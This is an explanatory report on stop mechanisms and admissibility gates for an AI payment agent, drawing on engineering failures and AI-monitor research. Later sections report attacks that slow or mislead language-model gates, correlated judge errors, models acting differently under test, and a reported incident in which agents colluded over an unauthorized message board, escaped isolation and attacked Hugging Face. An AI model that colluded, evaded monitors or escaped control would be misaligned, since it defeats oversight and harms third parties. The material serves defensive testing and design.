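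| Objections needed to stop a payment | Invalid payments missed | Valid payments stopped | Average time between misses | Spurious stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check alone | 1% | 0.1% | 20 days | 10 a day |
| Any of two | 0.01% | 0.2% | 2,000 days | 20 a day |
| Both of two | 2% | 0.0001% | 10 days | 1 in 100 days |
| Two of three | 0.03% | 0.0003% | About 670 days | 1 in about 33 days |

The two-of-three arrangement does better than a single check in both respects, but it requires running three checks on every payment. It still misses three times as many invalid payments as the any-of-two arrangement.

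### Spurious trips in process plants

Process engineers have dealt with this trade-off for decades. IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511 applies its approach to process plants. In these standards, a *safety instrumented function* is an automatic protection made up of sensors, a logic unit and devices such as shutdown valves. A *spurious trip* occurs when the protection acts although nothing is wrong.

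*Spurious activation analysis of safety-instrumented systems* explains that designers usually make these systems shut the plant down when a component fails or loses power, which makes needless shutdowns more likely. IEC 61511 therefore requires designers to specify a maximum spurious trip rate for each function, separately from the reliability it needs in an emergency. The payment company could likewise set one limit for missed violations and another for spurious stops, so that it would not have to express both in money.

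*Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) reports that engineers often neglect the spurious trip rate, and that neither standard gives a formula for it. Yet the rate affects safety as well as production. Operators may bypass a protection if spurious trips make them stop trusting it, and every restart is another chance for human error.

His simplest example is a pipeline with two shutdown valves, one behind the other. Closing either valve stops the flow, so only one has to work in an emergency. But either can also interrupt production by closing when it should not, so adding the second valve doubles the spurious trip rate.

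Plant formulas use rates over time instead of probabilities per decision. For three sensors with a majority vote, Ye gives

spurious trip rate = 6(1 − β)²λ²*T* + βλ

where λ is the rate of false alarms from one sensor, *T* is the time it takes to repair a sensor, and β is the share of false alarms with a cause common to all three. The first term covers two separate faults that overlap, which requires the second to occur before someone has repaired the first. The second term covers a single cause, such as a power surge, that sets off all the sensors at once.

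Suppose each sensor gives a false alarm once in ten years and a repair takes a hundredth of a year, or about four days. If the faults were independent, the plant would shut down needlessly about once in 1,700 years. If only 10 per cent of the faults had a shared cause, it would shut down needlessly about once in 95 years, and shared causes would account for 95 per cent of those shutdowns. Engineers therefore often leave out the term for independent faults. SINTEF's *Use of the PDS method for railway applications* describes a refinement that adjusts the shared-cause term for each voting arrangement.

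### Checks that make the same mistakes

Shared causes undermine the figures in the payment company's voting table in the same way. If supplier register failures set off both checks in the both-of-two arrangement, and account for 10 per cent of each check's false alarms, the company gets about one spurious stop a day instead of one every 100 days.

Misses can also coincide, especially when the checks are language models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured how often language-model judges err on the same cases. Each judge chose the better of two responses to a request, and the researchers compared its choice with a trusted answer. Their main group had ten judges, made from five openly available models with two prompts each.

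The average correlation between the errors of two judges was 0.21, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they always err together. For *n* judges with an average correlation of ρ, the number of independent judges that would supply the same amount of statistical information is

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

For ten judges this gives about 3.5. Hossain and colleagues caution that the figure describes lost information and does not predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

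More capable judges were more accurate, but their errors were also more correlated. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 come from three companies, and each was right in 91 to 93 per cent of cases. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. A majority vote of three independent judges with 92 per cent accuracy would be right about 98 per cent of the time. The actual majority was right 93.3 per cent of the time, so adding two judges improved accuracy very little.

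If two checks each miss a share *m* of invalid payments, and their misses have correlation ρ, the probability that both miss a given invalid payment is *m*² + ρ*m*(1 − *m*). With *m* = 1 per cent, the correlations that Hossain and colleagues measured would change the any-of-two arrangement as follows.

| Correlation between errors | Invalid payments missed by both | Average time between misses |
|---|---|---|
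| 0 | 0.01% | 2,000 days |
| 0.21 | 0.22% | 92 days |
| 0.56 | 0.56% | 35 days |
| 1 | 1% | 20 days |

The correlations come from a different task with much higher error rates, so the last column is only an illustration. Still, even the smaller correlation removes most of the benefit.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) supports the general finding. It compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with a third if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they had different designs and came from different companies. When one model graded another, it marked a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer itself. A gate that relies on a model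 similar to the agent may therefore approve the agent's mistakes.

Using another kind of automated judge may not be enough either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that the errors of language models were correlated with those of decision models, a different class of system, and that using one after the other brought only small gains. Possible causes include similar training and disagreement among the people who supplied the correct answers, but the paper's data could not separate them.

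Combining unlike judges helped in tests by Hossain and colleagues, but not always. Adding five weaker open models to six leading ones doubled the independent information, from 1.9 judges' worth to 3.8. The mixed group's majority vote was the most accurate on one set of questions, but on the other it reached 91.5 per cent, below the 93.3 per cent of the three leading models alone.

The payment company would probably gain more from checks that use different evidence. A language model can look for signs of forgery in the e-mail while ordinary code compares the account number with the register. A telephone call to a number already on file adds a third source. The model and the code would still fail together if both relied on the register and it was wrong.

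### Triggering the stop on purpose

The calculations so far cover only accidental invalid proposals, but anyone who can supply invalid input may also trigger the stop deliberately. If every forged invoice halts the whole service for 30 minutes, an attacker who sends one every half-hour can keep it down all day without stealing anything. This is a *denial-of-service* attack. Reducing the false-refusal rate does not prevent it, because the forged invoices really are invalid.

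Attackers can also exploit the gate's mistakes. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, showed that someone able to alter the text surrounding users' requests could make a safety classifier refuse more than 97 per cent of legitimate ones. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Shield to Target*, slowed language-model gates instead. When the gate blocked any action it had not finished checking within a time limit, it blocked 34 of 55 actions, and the agent completed three of ten tasks instead of five. When the gate allowed such actions, a payment went through without review. Ten tasks are a small sample, but they show that a time limit alone only determines whether the attacker can stop the agent's work or get actions through unchecked.

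The Border Gateway Protocol, which networks use to tell each other which routes they offer, had a similar problem. Under its original rules, a router that received a malformed message had to end the whole session with the neighbour that sent it, and so lost all the valid routes from that session as well. *Revised Error Handling for BGP UPDATE Messages* (Chen, Scudder and colleagues, 2015) explains that the neighbour was not necessarily at fault, because routers that did not recognize the faulty part of a message could pass it on unchecked. Copies of a single message could then end many sessions far from its origin.

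The revised standard keeps the session open in most cases and removes only the routes named in the malformed message. Routers within one network may then send traffic along inconsistent routes, and some destinations may become unreachable. Chen and colleagues expected such inconsistencies to be rare and considered them less serious than lost sessions. They also required routers to log the entire faulty message so that engineers could trace its cause. If a router cannot identify which routes a message concerns, it must still use a broader response, such as ending the session.

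### Limiting what an attacker can stop

The payment company has three main ways to limit the damage, and each gives something up.

The company can narrow the scope of each stop, as the internet engineers did. If it halts only one session for each forged invoice, the other 199 keep running. However, other sessions may have received the same forgery, and the check could miss it in any of them. The company also has to know which sessions an input has reached. If it does not, it is in the same position as the router that cannot read a message, and a broader stop may be the only safe option.

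If the company limits each sender to five invoices an hour, a flood from one address cannot occupy every session. However, a genuine supplier that sends 60 invoices at the end of the month would wait 12 hours, and an attacker can spread forgeries over many addresses. Limiting the number of stops is riskier than limiting the input. If a gate no longer halted sessions after its tenth stop of the day, an attacker would have a reason to cause ten stops first. A gate with such a limit should at least continue to refuse every invalid payment.

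Isolation by source confines the problem to the sessions that handle a particular group of senders. The company could reserve ten of its 200 sessions for invoices from unknown senders. An attacker who kept all ten halted would take away 5 per cent of the company's session time, but the company would still pay established suppliers. New suppliers would have to wait, though, and the ten sessions might be idle on some days and overloaded on others. Isolation also depends on identifying the sender correctly. A fraudster who can impersonate the supplier of machine parts could also hold up that supplier's genuine invoices. The company should therefore assign invoices to sessions by verified identity, not by the name in the e-mail.

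## Cases where systems stopped on bad data, or failed to stop

Bad data can stop an entire service without any attacker. It has caused failures in a rocket, a national air traffic system and two of the companies that run much of the internet's infrastructure. The trading firm Knight Capital's system failed to stop, and it sent faulty orders to the stock market for about 45 minutes because no automatic control blocked them.

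### Ariane 5, 1996

The first Ariane 5 rocket took off from French Guiana on 4 June 1996 and broke up within a minute. The Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traced the loss to a failed number conversion. The rocket had two inertial reference units, computers that measure its orientation and movement, with identical hardware and software. One was active and the other was on standby. About 30 seconds after lift-off, the software in both units tried to convert a 64-bit value related to horizontal velocity into a 16-bit integer, but the value exceeded 32,767, the largest number such an integer can hold.

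The software came from Ariane 4, on which the value had always stayed within the limit, but Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast. The conversion also served no purpose in flight. It was part of a routine that aligns the unit before launch. On Ariane 4, the routine kept running for a while so that a launch team could quickly resume an interrupted countdown. A team had used this feature once, in 1989.

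Engineers had identified seven variables that could cause such an error but protected only four, because they wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80 per cent and believed the other three would stay within their limits. Nobody tested this belief against Ariane 5's planned trajectory.

The software detected the failed conversion. For any such error, the specification required the unit to report a failure, save the details in permanent memory and shut down its processor. The standby unit shut down first, and the active unit followed about 0.05 seconds later for the same reason. The main computer had no working unit to switch to. It read the active unit's diagnostic output as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred. The rocket turned sharply and began to break up, and its self-destruct system destroyed it as designed.

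This was not a fail-stop system in Schneider's sense, because the main computer kept acting on output from a unit that had halted. The rocket also had no safe state to enter. A unit that shut down could not restart in flight because it could not easily recalculate the rocket's orientation.

The Inquiry Board concluded that the shutdown had switched off two healthy units. It blamed a design culture that considered only random hardware faults, for which an identical backup is a reasonable remedy. The Board recommended switching off the alignment routine after lift-off, testing with realistic flight data and confining errors to the task in which they occur. It also recommended that sensors should never stop sending their best available data. Continuing to send data would probably have helped here, because the error was in a calculation the rocket did not need. If the orientation data had been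 wrong, the main computer would also have needed a warning not to rely on it.

The saved error details were useful, but radio had transmitted them only from the unit that failed first, so investigators had to recover the other unit from debris scattered over about 12 square kilometres of mangrove swamp and savanna. The Board therefore also asked for more data to be transmitted when a component fails.

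### The UK air traffic failure of 28 August 2023

NATS, the company that controls most air traffic over the UK, has a system that extracts the British part of each flight plan and passes it on for display to controllers. On a busy bank holiday Monday, it received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), written by a panel that the UK regulator had appointed, explains what happened next:

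1. The software found the point where the flight would enter UK airspace.
2. It looked for the exit point in the airline's original plan, but the plan did not name it. Nor did the plan name the next point along the route.
3. The point after that was Deauville in France, which has the code DVL. The original plan did contain DVL, but there it meant Devil's Lake in North Dakota.
4. The software therefore had a flight that left UK airspace long before entering it, and could not extract a valid route.

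The system raised a critical error and disconnected itself, as designed, to keep wrong data from reaching controllers. The backup took over, received the same plan and did the same. According to NATS (2023), both had stopped within 20 seconds.

The flight plan itself was valid. NATS had described how to handle duplicate names in a design document, but the manufacturer, Frequentis Comsoft, left that logic out of the code by mistake. Withholding the impossible route was still right, because a controller might have relied on it. The harm came from the decision to stop processing every other plan as well, because staff could enter only about 60 plans an hour by hand, whereas the system typically handled 800 an hour at busy times.

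Restarting did not help because the system that delivered the flight plans removed a plan from its queue only after receiving confirmation that it had been processed. The faulty plan was never confirmed, so each time the processing system reconnected, it received the same plan and stopped again. The log recorded the error and its time, but NATS acknowledged in its final report that the log did not identify the flight plan responsible.

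The failure began at 08:32. An engineer with the authority to perform a full restart was on call at home and arrived at 11:47, after driving through heavy traffic. NATS contacted the manufacturer at 12:39, and within about 20 minutes the manufacturer's engineers had found a way to isolate the plan. Automatic processing resumed at 14:27, nearly six hours after it stopped.

Controllers still had four hours of flight plans in storage, but these became less accurate as aircraft changed their routes and departure times. NATS therefore began to restrict traffic at 11:00, well before the stored plans ran out. It allowed 360 flights an hour at first, then 60, then 30, though it exempted some flights. About 5,600 flights operated that day, of about 7,500 forecast. NATS found no safety incidents. The Civil Aviation Authority estimated that the failure affected more than 700,000 passengers, and its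 panel estimated the total cost at roughly £75 million to £100 million. Counting only this outage, the system had been available for about 99.99 per cent of its nearly five years in service.

NATS defended the decision to stop. It told the panel that the error had prevented the software from completing the checks that would have removed the plan from the queue and sent it to staff. The software also could not determine whether the error affected one plan or many. The manufacturer added that messages must stay in order because later ones update earlier ones, so losing one could corrupt others.

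The panel still thought that the system should have set the plan aside. This position seems stronger, because the system could have quarantined the plan, alerted staff and tried the next one, then stopped if several failed in a row. Staff could enter 60 plans an hour, so they could have entered that one themselves. The manufacturer agreed, with hindsight, that the design should have kept the backup from receiving a plan that had already stopped the primary system.

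NATS immediately added filters to catch similar plans, and on 19 September it installed a correction for the duplicate-name error. These changes remove one cause of stopping, but the system still stops after an unexplained error. The panel also recommended reviewing where NATS uses different software in its backups. NATS does this for its most safety-critical systems, such as radar and radio, and said cost was the main obstacle elsewhere.

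NATS estimated that about 200 extra staff, at £10.75 million a year, could serve as a backup for 80 per cent of the automatic capacity during the busiest seven months. Five years of this would cost about £54 million, less than the failure did. But one failure is too few to estimate how often such failures occur, and NATS argued that so much manual entry would introduce dangerous errors. The panel accepted that the expense was not justified.

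### Google Cloud, June 2025

Ariane 5 and the air traffic system stopped because their specifications required it. In Google Cloud's failure on 12 June 2025, however, the checking program itself crashed.

The program, Service Control, decides whether a customer's request may proceed, using checks such as whether the customer has permission and has stayed within a usage quota. According to Google's incident report, engineers had added a new kind of quota check two weeks earlier. They installed the code region by region, but no policy used it yet, so the gradual rollout never tested the part that would fail.

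On 12 June, a new policy with blank fields entered the database, which copied it to every region within seconds. Service Control's new code had no error handling for blank fields, so it crashed, restarted, read the same policy and crashed again. Requests that needed its approval failed, so in effect the system failed closed. Other regions could not act as a standby because they ran the same code and had received the same policy.

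Google's engineers found the cause within ten minutes, and within about 40 minutes they had used the new check's off switch to disable it everywhere. Most regions then recovered, but in one of the largest, so many copies of Service Control restarted at once that they overloaded the database. Recovery there took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes.

Google promised to separate the checks so that Service Control would fail open if one of them broke. It also promised to spread global data changes gradually, leaving time to detect problems. Failing open makes sense for a quota check, because letting some customers exceed their quota for an hour does less harm than refusing everyone. Failing open would be much more dangerous for the check that a customer has permission to see the data.

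### Cloudflare, November 2025

Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites and helps them block attacks. One of its services scores each request by how likely it is to come from a bot. The scoring model reads a configuration file that lists the characteristics, or *features*, it uses, and Cloudflare produces a new version every five minutes.

On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions caused duplicate entries in a Cloudflare file that normally listed about 60 features. The software had reserved memory for 200, and the new file exceeded that limit. According to Cloudflare, the code checked the limit but did not handle the resulting error, so the program crashed and websites returned error pages.

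An older version of the same software kept traffic moving but gave every request a score of zero. Customers who blocked low-scoring requests therefore turned away people as well as bots. A default value can cause a failure if another system treats it as a real measurement.

The file reached machines across Cloudflare's network, so spare machines offered no protection. The errors began at about 11:20 UTC. At first, only part of the database had the new permissions, so each five-minute update could produce either a good file or a bad one. The service recovered and failed repeatedly, which led staff to suspect an attack. Engineers eventually stopped producing new files and distributed an earlier one that worked. Most traffic was flowing normally by 14:30, and all services had recovered by 17:06.

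Cloudflare decided to check its own configuration files as strictly as it checks input from customers. In December, it specified that if a file is corrupt or exceeds a limit, the software should log the error, then either use a version known to work or let traffic through without a score. It added that some services might let customers choose whether to fail open or closed.

It made this commitment after a second outage, on 5 December, which lasted about 25 minutes and affected around 28 per cent of its web traffic. Engineers triggered the outage when they switched off a rule using a mechanism they had never used on that type of rule before, which exposed an old programming error.

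### When to use the last valid data

The remedies proposed after the Ariane 5, Google and Cloudflare failures all favoured continuing to operate in some form. They differ in detail because the data and the risks differ. A rocket needs an estimate of its orientation at every moment, and an old estimate soon becomes useless. Cloudflare's list of bot features may remain adequate for hours, and Google's quota check can be skipped for a while.

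Stored data can quickly lose its value. In the air traffic case, NATS had four hours of stored flight plans but had to restrict flights after two and a half hours. A system that falls back on its last valid data therefore needs a time limit for doing so.

The payment company could apply this differently to each file. If a new version of its payment rules arrives empty, the gate can keep enforcing the previous version, including the €50,000 limit. If the supplier register fails to load, yesterday's copy might still contain an account that finance removed this morning after discovering fraud. The gate could use the old copy for small payments to long-standing suppliers and hold all other payments.

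### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital, an American trading firm, installed new software on its order-routing servers in late July 2012. According to an October 2013 order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a technician did not copy the new code to one of eight servers, and Knight had no rule requiring a second person to check the installation.

The new software reused a setting that had once activated a trading function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using this function in 2003 but left it on the servers. When the market opened on 1 August, orders with that setting reached all eight servers. Seven handled them correctly, but the eighth activated Power Peg.

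Power Peg broke each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. It had originally used a counter to stop when the customer's order was complete. Knight moved that counter to another part of the system in 2005 and did not retest Power Peg. As a result, the eighth server kept sending orders after customers' orders were complete.

Before trading began, an internal system sent Knight staff 97 e-mails that mentioned Power Peg and an error. Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. They were like the advisory flags in Wang's agent tests.

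The account that received the unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to any control that could block orders. While processing 212 customer orders, the faulty server made more than four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of some stocks and owing about $3.15 billion of others. These positions grew by an average of almost $2.5 million a second, so they would have reached an enforced limit in about one second.

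The other seven servers could have been a working standby, but staff trying to fix the problem removed the new code from them. Incoming orders then activated Power Peg on those servers too, which made the failure worse. Knight had no written procedure for such an incident. Its trading continued for about 45 minutes and cost the firm more than $460 million.

### The market-access rule

The United States already had a rule against this kind of failure. SEC Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, applies to brokers with direct access to a stock exchange. They must have automatic controls that:

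- reject orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit;
- reject apparently erroneous orders, judged by their price, their size or whether they repeat earlier ones;
- block orders that break regulatory requirements that apply before an order enters the market;
- restrict trading systems to authorized people.

The first three controls must act before an order reaches the exchange, so they are admissibility checks placed before the commit point. In general, the broker must control them directly and exclusively, so a customer cannot switch them off. The broker must also review the controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify each year that they comply with the rule.

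The SEC found that Knight's controls did not meet these requirements, and Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the first case the SEC brought under the rule. The case shows that legally requiring a gate is not enough if nobody verifies that the limits are connected to it. The rule also concentrates on rejecting orders, and does not set out a procedure for shutting down a faulty trading system or deciding when it may resume.

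### Stops in AI incidents

Perez tried to measure how often people stop harmful AI systems, using a collection of about 1,400 incidents of AI harm. Two language models from different laboratories independently classified the incidents, following a protocol fixed in advance. In about 80 per cent of the 1,213 incidents that remained in the analysis, the system was not stopped.

For incidents in which a stop would have been possible, the analysis identified what was missing.

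| Type of harm or system | What was mostly missing |
|---|---|
| Informational, economic and societal harm | Legal or institutional authority to stop the system |
| Physical harm | Technical means to stop it |
| AI agents | Technical means to stop them |

Harmful chatbots and agents may keep running for different reasons. The operator of a chatbot that spreads false claims about someone can usually switch it off, but the victim may be unable to make the operator do so. An agent that acts through several companies' servers may keep running even after someone with the authority to stop it orders it to stop.

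Fixing the protocol in advance prevents a researcher from adjusting the categories to suit the results. Using two models exposes some mistakes, though not those that both make. The models also had to classify incidents by whether a stop would have been possible, which nobody can observe. If the accounts of an incident do not mention a stop, a model may record that there was none.

The choice of incidents matters even more, because a collection of harms will tend to leave out systems that someone stopped before they did any damage. The 80 per cent figure therefore does not mean that people fail to stop four out of five dangerous AI systems. The study is also a draft by a single author, and its results need independent confirmation.

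Someone other than a system's operator may stop it. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, detected and stopped an intrusion before learning that it came from a group of OpenAI's agents.

### Patterns across the cases

| Case | Trigger | Response | Standby | Duration and damage | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ariane 5, 1996 | A number too large to convert | Both guidance units shut down | Failed first, for the same reason | Rocket lost within a minute | Keep sending the best available data |
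| UK air traffic, 2023 | One flight plan with a duplicate place code | Automatic processing stopped | Stopped on the same plan within 20 seconds | Nearly 6 hours; £75–100 million | Filter similar plans and correct the code |
| Google Cloud, 2025 | A policy with blank fields | The checking program crashed repeatedly | Other regions received the same policy | Up to 2 hours 40 minutes | Fail open and spread data gradually |
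| Cloudflare, 2025 | A configuration file over its limit | Traffic software crashed | Other machines received the same file | About 3 hours for most traffic | Use the last valid file or skip scoring |
| Knight Capital, 2012 | Old code on one of eight servers | Trading continued | Staff spread the fault to the other seven | 45 minutes; over $460 million | Enforce limits before orders reach the market |

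Famous failures are a biased sample because a stop that works usually attracts little attention, while one that strands 700,000 passengers leads to a public inquiry. NATS runs about 270 systems and deals with unexpected faults every day, but only two technical events delayed flights between January and October 2023. The cases in this section can show what made particular failures worse, but not whether stopping does more harm than good.

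Backups gave little protection when they ran the same software on the input that had made the primary system fail. To avoid this, a backup could use different software, as NATS does for radar, or refuse input that has just stopped the primary system. Refusing the input is usually cheaper, but it works only if the system can identify which input caused the failure.

In the four cases where systems stopped, the stop also affected much more than the bad data. One flight plan halted the processing of hundreds of others, and one list of bot features took down websites that had no faults. Knight also needed only a narrow stop, since blocking one account's orders would have contained most of the loss.

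Finding the cause sometimes took much longer than removing it. NATS worked on the problem for more than four hours before it called the manufacturer, which needed about 20 minutes. Google's engineers found the faulty policy in ten minutes and already had a switch to turn off the code that read it. If the payment gate stops on an invoice, the person on call should see the decision record before anyone tries a restart.

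## Testing the check, the shutdown and the record

Knight Capital had a $2 million limit that was not connected to any control that could block orders. One test order above the limit would have revealed this before the market opened. The payment company can look for similar gaps before its agent handles real money. It needs a copy of the system with the same gate, register and log, connected to a simulated bank that accepts every order and records when it arrived. The bank's records then show the testers what the gate sent, without relying on the gate's own record.

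### Seeded violations and near-valid cases

In the first test, the testers submit proposals to the gate for which they already know the correct verdict. For each rule, they write one proposal that breaks it and a valid one that differs as little as possible from the first.

| Rule | The gate should block | The gate should release |
|---|---|---|
| Payment limit | €50,000.01 | €50,000.00 |
| Registered account | Account ending 7725 | Account ending 7752 |
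| No double payment | An invoice the company paid yesterday | A new invoice for the same amount from the same supplier |
| Daily total per supplier | A second invoice for €30,000, proposed in another session | A second invoice for €20,000, proposed in another session |
| Current data | An account that finance removed a minute ago | An account that finance added a minute ago |

The testers should report missed violations and false refusals separately, because overall accuracy can be high even when the gate misses every violation. If five of 10,000 proposals were invalid, a gate that released everything would be right 99.95 per cent of the time.

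If a deterministic rule misses a seeded violation, the program has a bug, and the testers should fix it and keep the case as a permanent test. For a learned classifier, the company has to decide beforehand what miss rate it can accept.

Some tests should run over several messages. In *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, Kumari describes a November 2026 paper in which Anthropic argued that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not reveal how models behave in real situations. A fraudster might send three harmless e-mails before the one with the new account number. The earlier e-mails wouldn't affect a check that compares account numbers, but they might mislead a classifier that reads the whole conversation.

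### Faults in the gate, the log and the network

In *fault injection*, testers cause a fault on purpose and compare the system's response with the design. They should write down the expected response first, because almost any behaviour can seem reasonable afterwards.

| Fault | Expected response | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The gate crashes after storing an "allow" verdict but before sending the order | After restarting, it asks the bank about the order, then sends it once | The simulated bank has one order |
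| The gate freezes without crashing | Tools wait or return an error | The simulated bank has no new orders |
| The supplier register stops responding | The verdict is "indeterminate", and the gate retries a limited number of times | The log contains no "deny" for this reason |
| The log's disk is full | New payments stop, but the gate can still ask about earlier orders | The simulated bank receives enquiries but no orders |
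| The connection fails after the bank accepts an order | The gate asks before sending it again | The simulated bank has one order |

A single crash at a random moment tests very little, because an error may appear only in the few milliseconds between two steps. The testers should therefore crash the gate before and after each write to the log and each message to the bank. If the company has a standby gate, they should also check that it keeps running when given an input that crashes the main one, because in the UK air traffic failure the same input stopped both systems.

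### Stopping many agents at once

Next, the testers latch the whole service while all 200 sessions are busy. Simple programs can replace the agents and submit proposals much faster than the agents would. An order that left the gate just before the latch may still reach the bank just after it, so the testers have to check that each late order has a verdict and a sending time from before the latch. A late order that lacks either is a failure. The testers also have to wait long enough to catch delayed retries. If a tool retries failed requests after an hour, a ten-minute wait would miss them.

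Tsipursky's *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command* describes a similar drill for network operators. An employee asks a test agent to make several harmless simulated changes, including a notification to a vendor and a queued account update. Halfway through, the employee withdraws the agent's permission. A green light on a dashboard does not count as evidence, so someone then checks independently whether the queued actions stopped, the credentials no longer work, the agent's subtasks ended and the logs recorded what happened.

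In November 2026, Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* proposed a *stand-down drill* for agents that work as a team. The organization orders the agents to stop, then checks that they can no longer reach any system and have ceased all activity. They should have no access to the organization's systems until they pass. The argument for testing agents together is based on the attack on Hugging Face in July. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, found that roughly 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to work separately, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them took part in the attack. This is a good reason to run a drill, but neither source gives results from one, so there is no evidence yet of how many faults it finds.

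For the payment company, a drill could start with a session that has read the forged e-mail. Before latching the session, the testers let it leave a note in a shared folder asking other sessions to pay the €31,800. If another session proposes the payment, the gate should still refuse it because the account number is wrong, but the company will have learned that a task can continue after the session that started it has been stopped. The company could then also latch the invoice, so that no session can pay it until someone in finance has investigated.

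The testers should also use an agent that ignores the order to stop, because a drill with only cooperative agents doesn't show whether the latch can stop one that disobeys.

### Tampering with the record

In the fourth test, one team alters some copies of the log and leaves others unchanged. A checker from outside the company receives a copy, the checkpoints and the simulated bank's statement, without knowing whether the copy was altered. The unchanged copies show how often the checker raises a false alarm.

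| Alteration | What should reveal it |
|---|---|
| Change an old amount and recalculate the chain | The last outside checkpoint |
| Delete an old refusal and recalculate the chain | The last outside checkpoint |
| Delete a payment made since the last checkpoint | The bank statement |
| Delete a refusal made since the last checkpoint | Nothing, unless another program also recorded it |
| Prevent the gate from recording a payment | The bank statement |

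The fourth alteration will probably succeed, and the company should disclose this limit. A checklist from SANS, a security training organization, includes the question of whether a team could prove that nobody had tampered with its records, or could only report finding no evidence of tampering. The payment company could prove this only for records that a checkpoint covers.

### Rehearsing the restart

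The restart test measures the time from the stop to the next valid payment. Someone has to receive the alert, read the record, find the cause, reset the latch and give the start command. The gate then rechecks the waiting proposals. Timing each step separately shows where the delay is. The SANS checklist also covers whether anyone would respond within an hour on a Saturday, and when the organization last actually replaced all its credentials.

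Some rehearsals should be designed so that the right decision is to leave the service off. If the testers leave the forged e-mail in the inbox and the employee resets the session anyway, the review has failed, even if it was fast.

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern about its own models, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Staff are expected to pause the activity if it likely violates a critical security boundary, unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. Together these limits allow an hour, in which about 417 proposals would arrive at the payment company, so the gate has to latch before anyone reads the alert.

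Recorded incidents can help test such limits. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that OpenAI replayed the activity from the Hugging Face attack through its improved monitoring system. In the replay, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their isolated environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. OpenAI already knew about this attack when it improved the system, so the replay is weak evidence about new kinds of attack. The system's response to a real incident in September is more informative. Within 15 minutes, the system flagged a model that had reached the internet, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. All these figures come from OpenAI.

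### How much a clean result proves

Suppose the gate blocks all of 3,000 invalid test proposals. If it really missed a share *p* of such proposals, the probability of this clean result would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. For *p* = 0.1 per cent, that is about 5 per cent. A gate that misses 0.1 per cent or more would therefore pass the test at most one time in 20, and statisticians express this as 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate is below 0.1 per cent. For *n* independent tests without a failure, the limit follows from

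(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. The same limit has very different consequences for the two kinds of error, because the company has five invalid proposals a day and 9,995 valid ones.

| Clean tests of each kind | Upper limit on the error rate | Missed violations, at most | False refusals, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1 in 20 days | 100 a day |
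| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1 in 200 days | 10 a day |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 in 2,000 days | 1 a day |

The company therefore needs more valid test cases than invalid ones if it wants few interruptions.

One failure in 3,000 tests raises the limit from 0.10 to about 0.16 per cent. If the programmers fix the fault, they need new tests to restore the lower limit, because they have fitted the program to the old ones. Claims about several rules at once require more evidence. To be 95 per cent confident that all five layers of the payment check have error rates below 0.1 per cent, the company needs about 4,600 clean tests of each layer.

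The tests must also be independent. Submitting one proposal 3,000 times to a deterministic gate is a single test. If the testers make 100 small variations on each of 30 forged e-mails, they may have closer to 30 independent tests than 3,000, and 30 tests without a failure support a limit of only about 10 per cent.

Some faults are too rare to show up in testing, even when the tests are independent, but common enough to matter in use. Joshua Clymer makes this point about AI systems in *Should the AI safety community prioritize safety cases*. A gate that wrongly refuses 0.05 per cent of valid payments has a 22 per cent chance of passing 3,000 tests without an error. With about 10,000 valid payments a day, it would refuse about five of them daily.

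### Changed models and adversaries

The 3/*n* limit applies only to inputs like those in the test. A new model in the payment agent could change which proposals the gate receives, even though a deterministic gate would still give the same result for any given proposal. For example, if the old model never split an invoice into instalments, the testers may not have tried that case. The gate therefore needs new tests when the model changes, as do classifiers that read the agent's messages and everything that depends on how the agent reacts to a stop.

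Models may also behave differently during a test, a concern Sharma's *AI Security and Guardrails Take Focus at AI Safety Connect* cites from the International AI Safety Report 2026. The stand-down drill doesn't avoid this problem, but the shutdown test with simple programs does, because no model takes part in it.

An adversary is a bigger problem for the calculation because he chooses his inputs. If a classifier misses forged invoices in one unusual file format, a test on thousands of ordinary forgeries may show no errors, but a fraudster who discovers the format can get every forged invoice past the classifier.

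Testers therefore have to search for failures as an attacker would, and change their approach after each refusal. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company continuously has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, escape security boundaries or contact agents they should be isolated from. A search that finds nothing shows only that these attackers did not succeed in the time they had, and the 3/*n* limit does not apply to it.

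### What a proof adds

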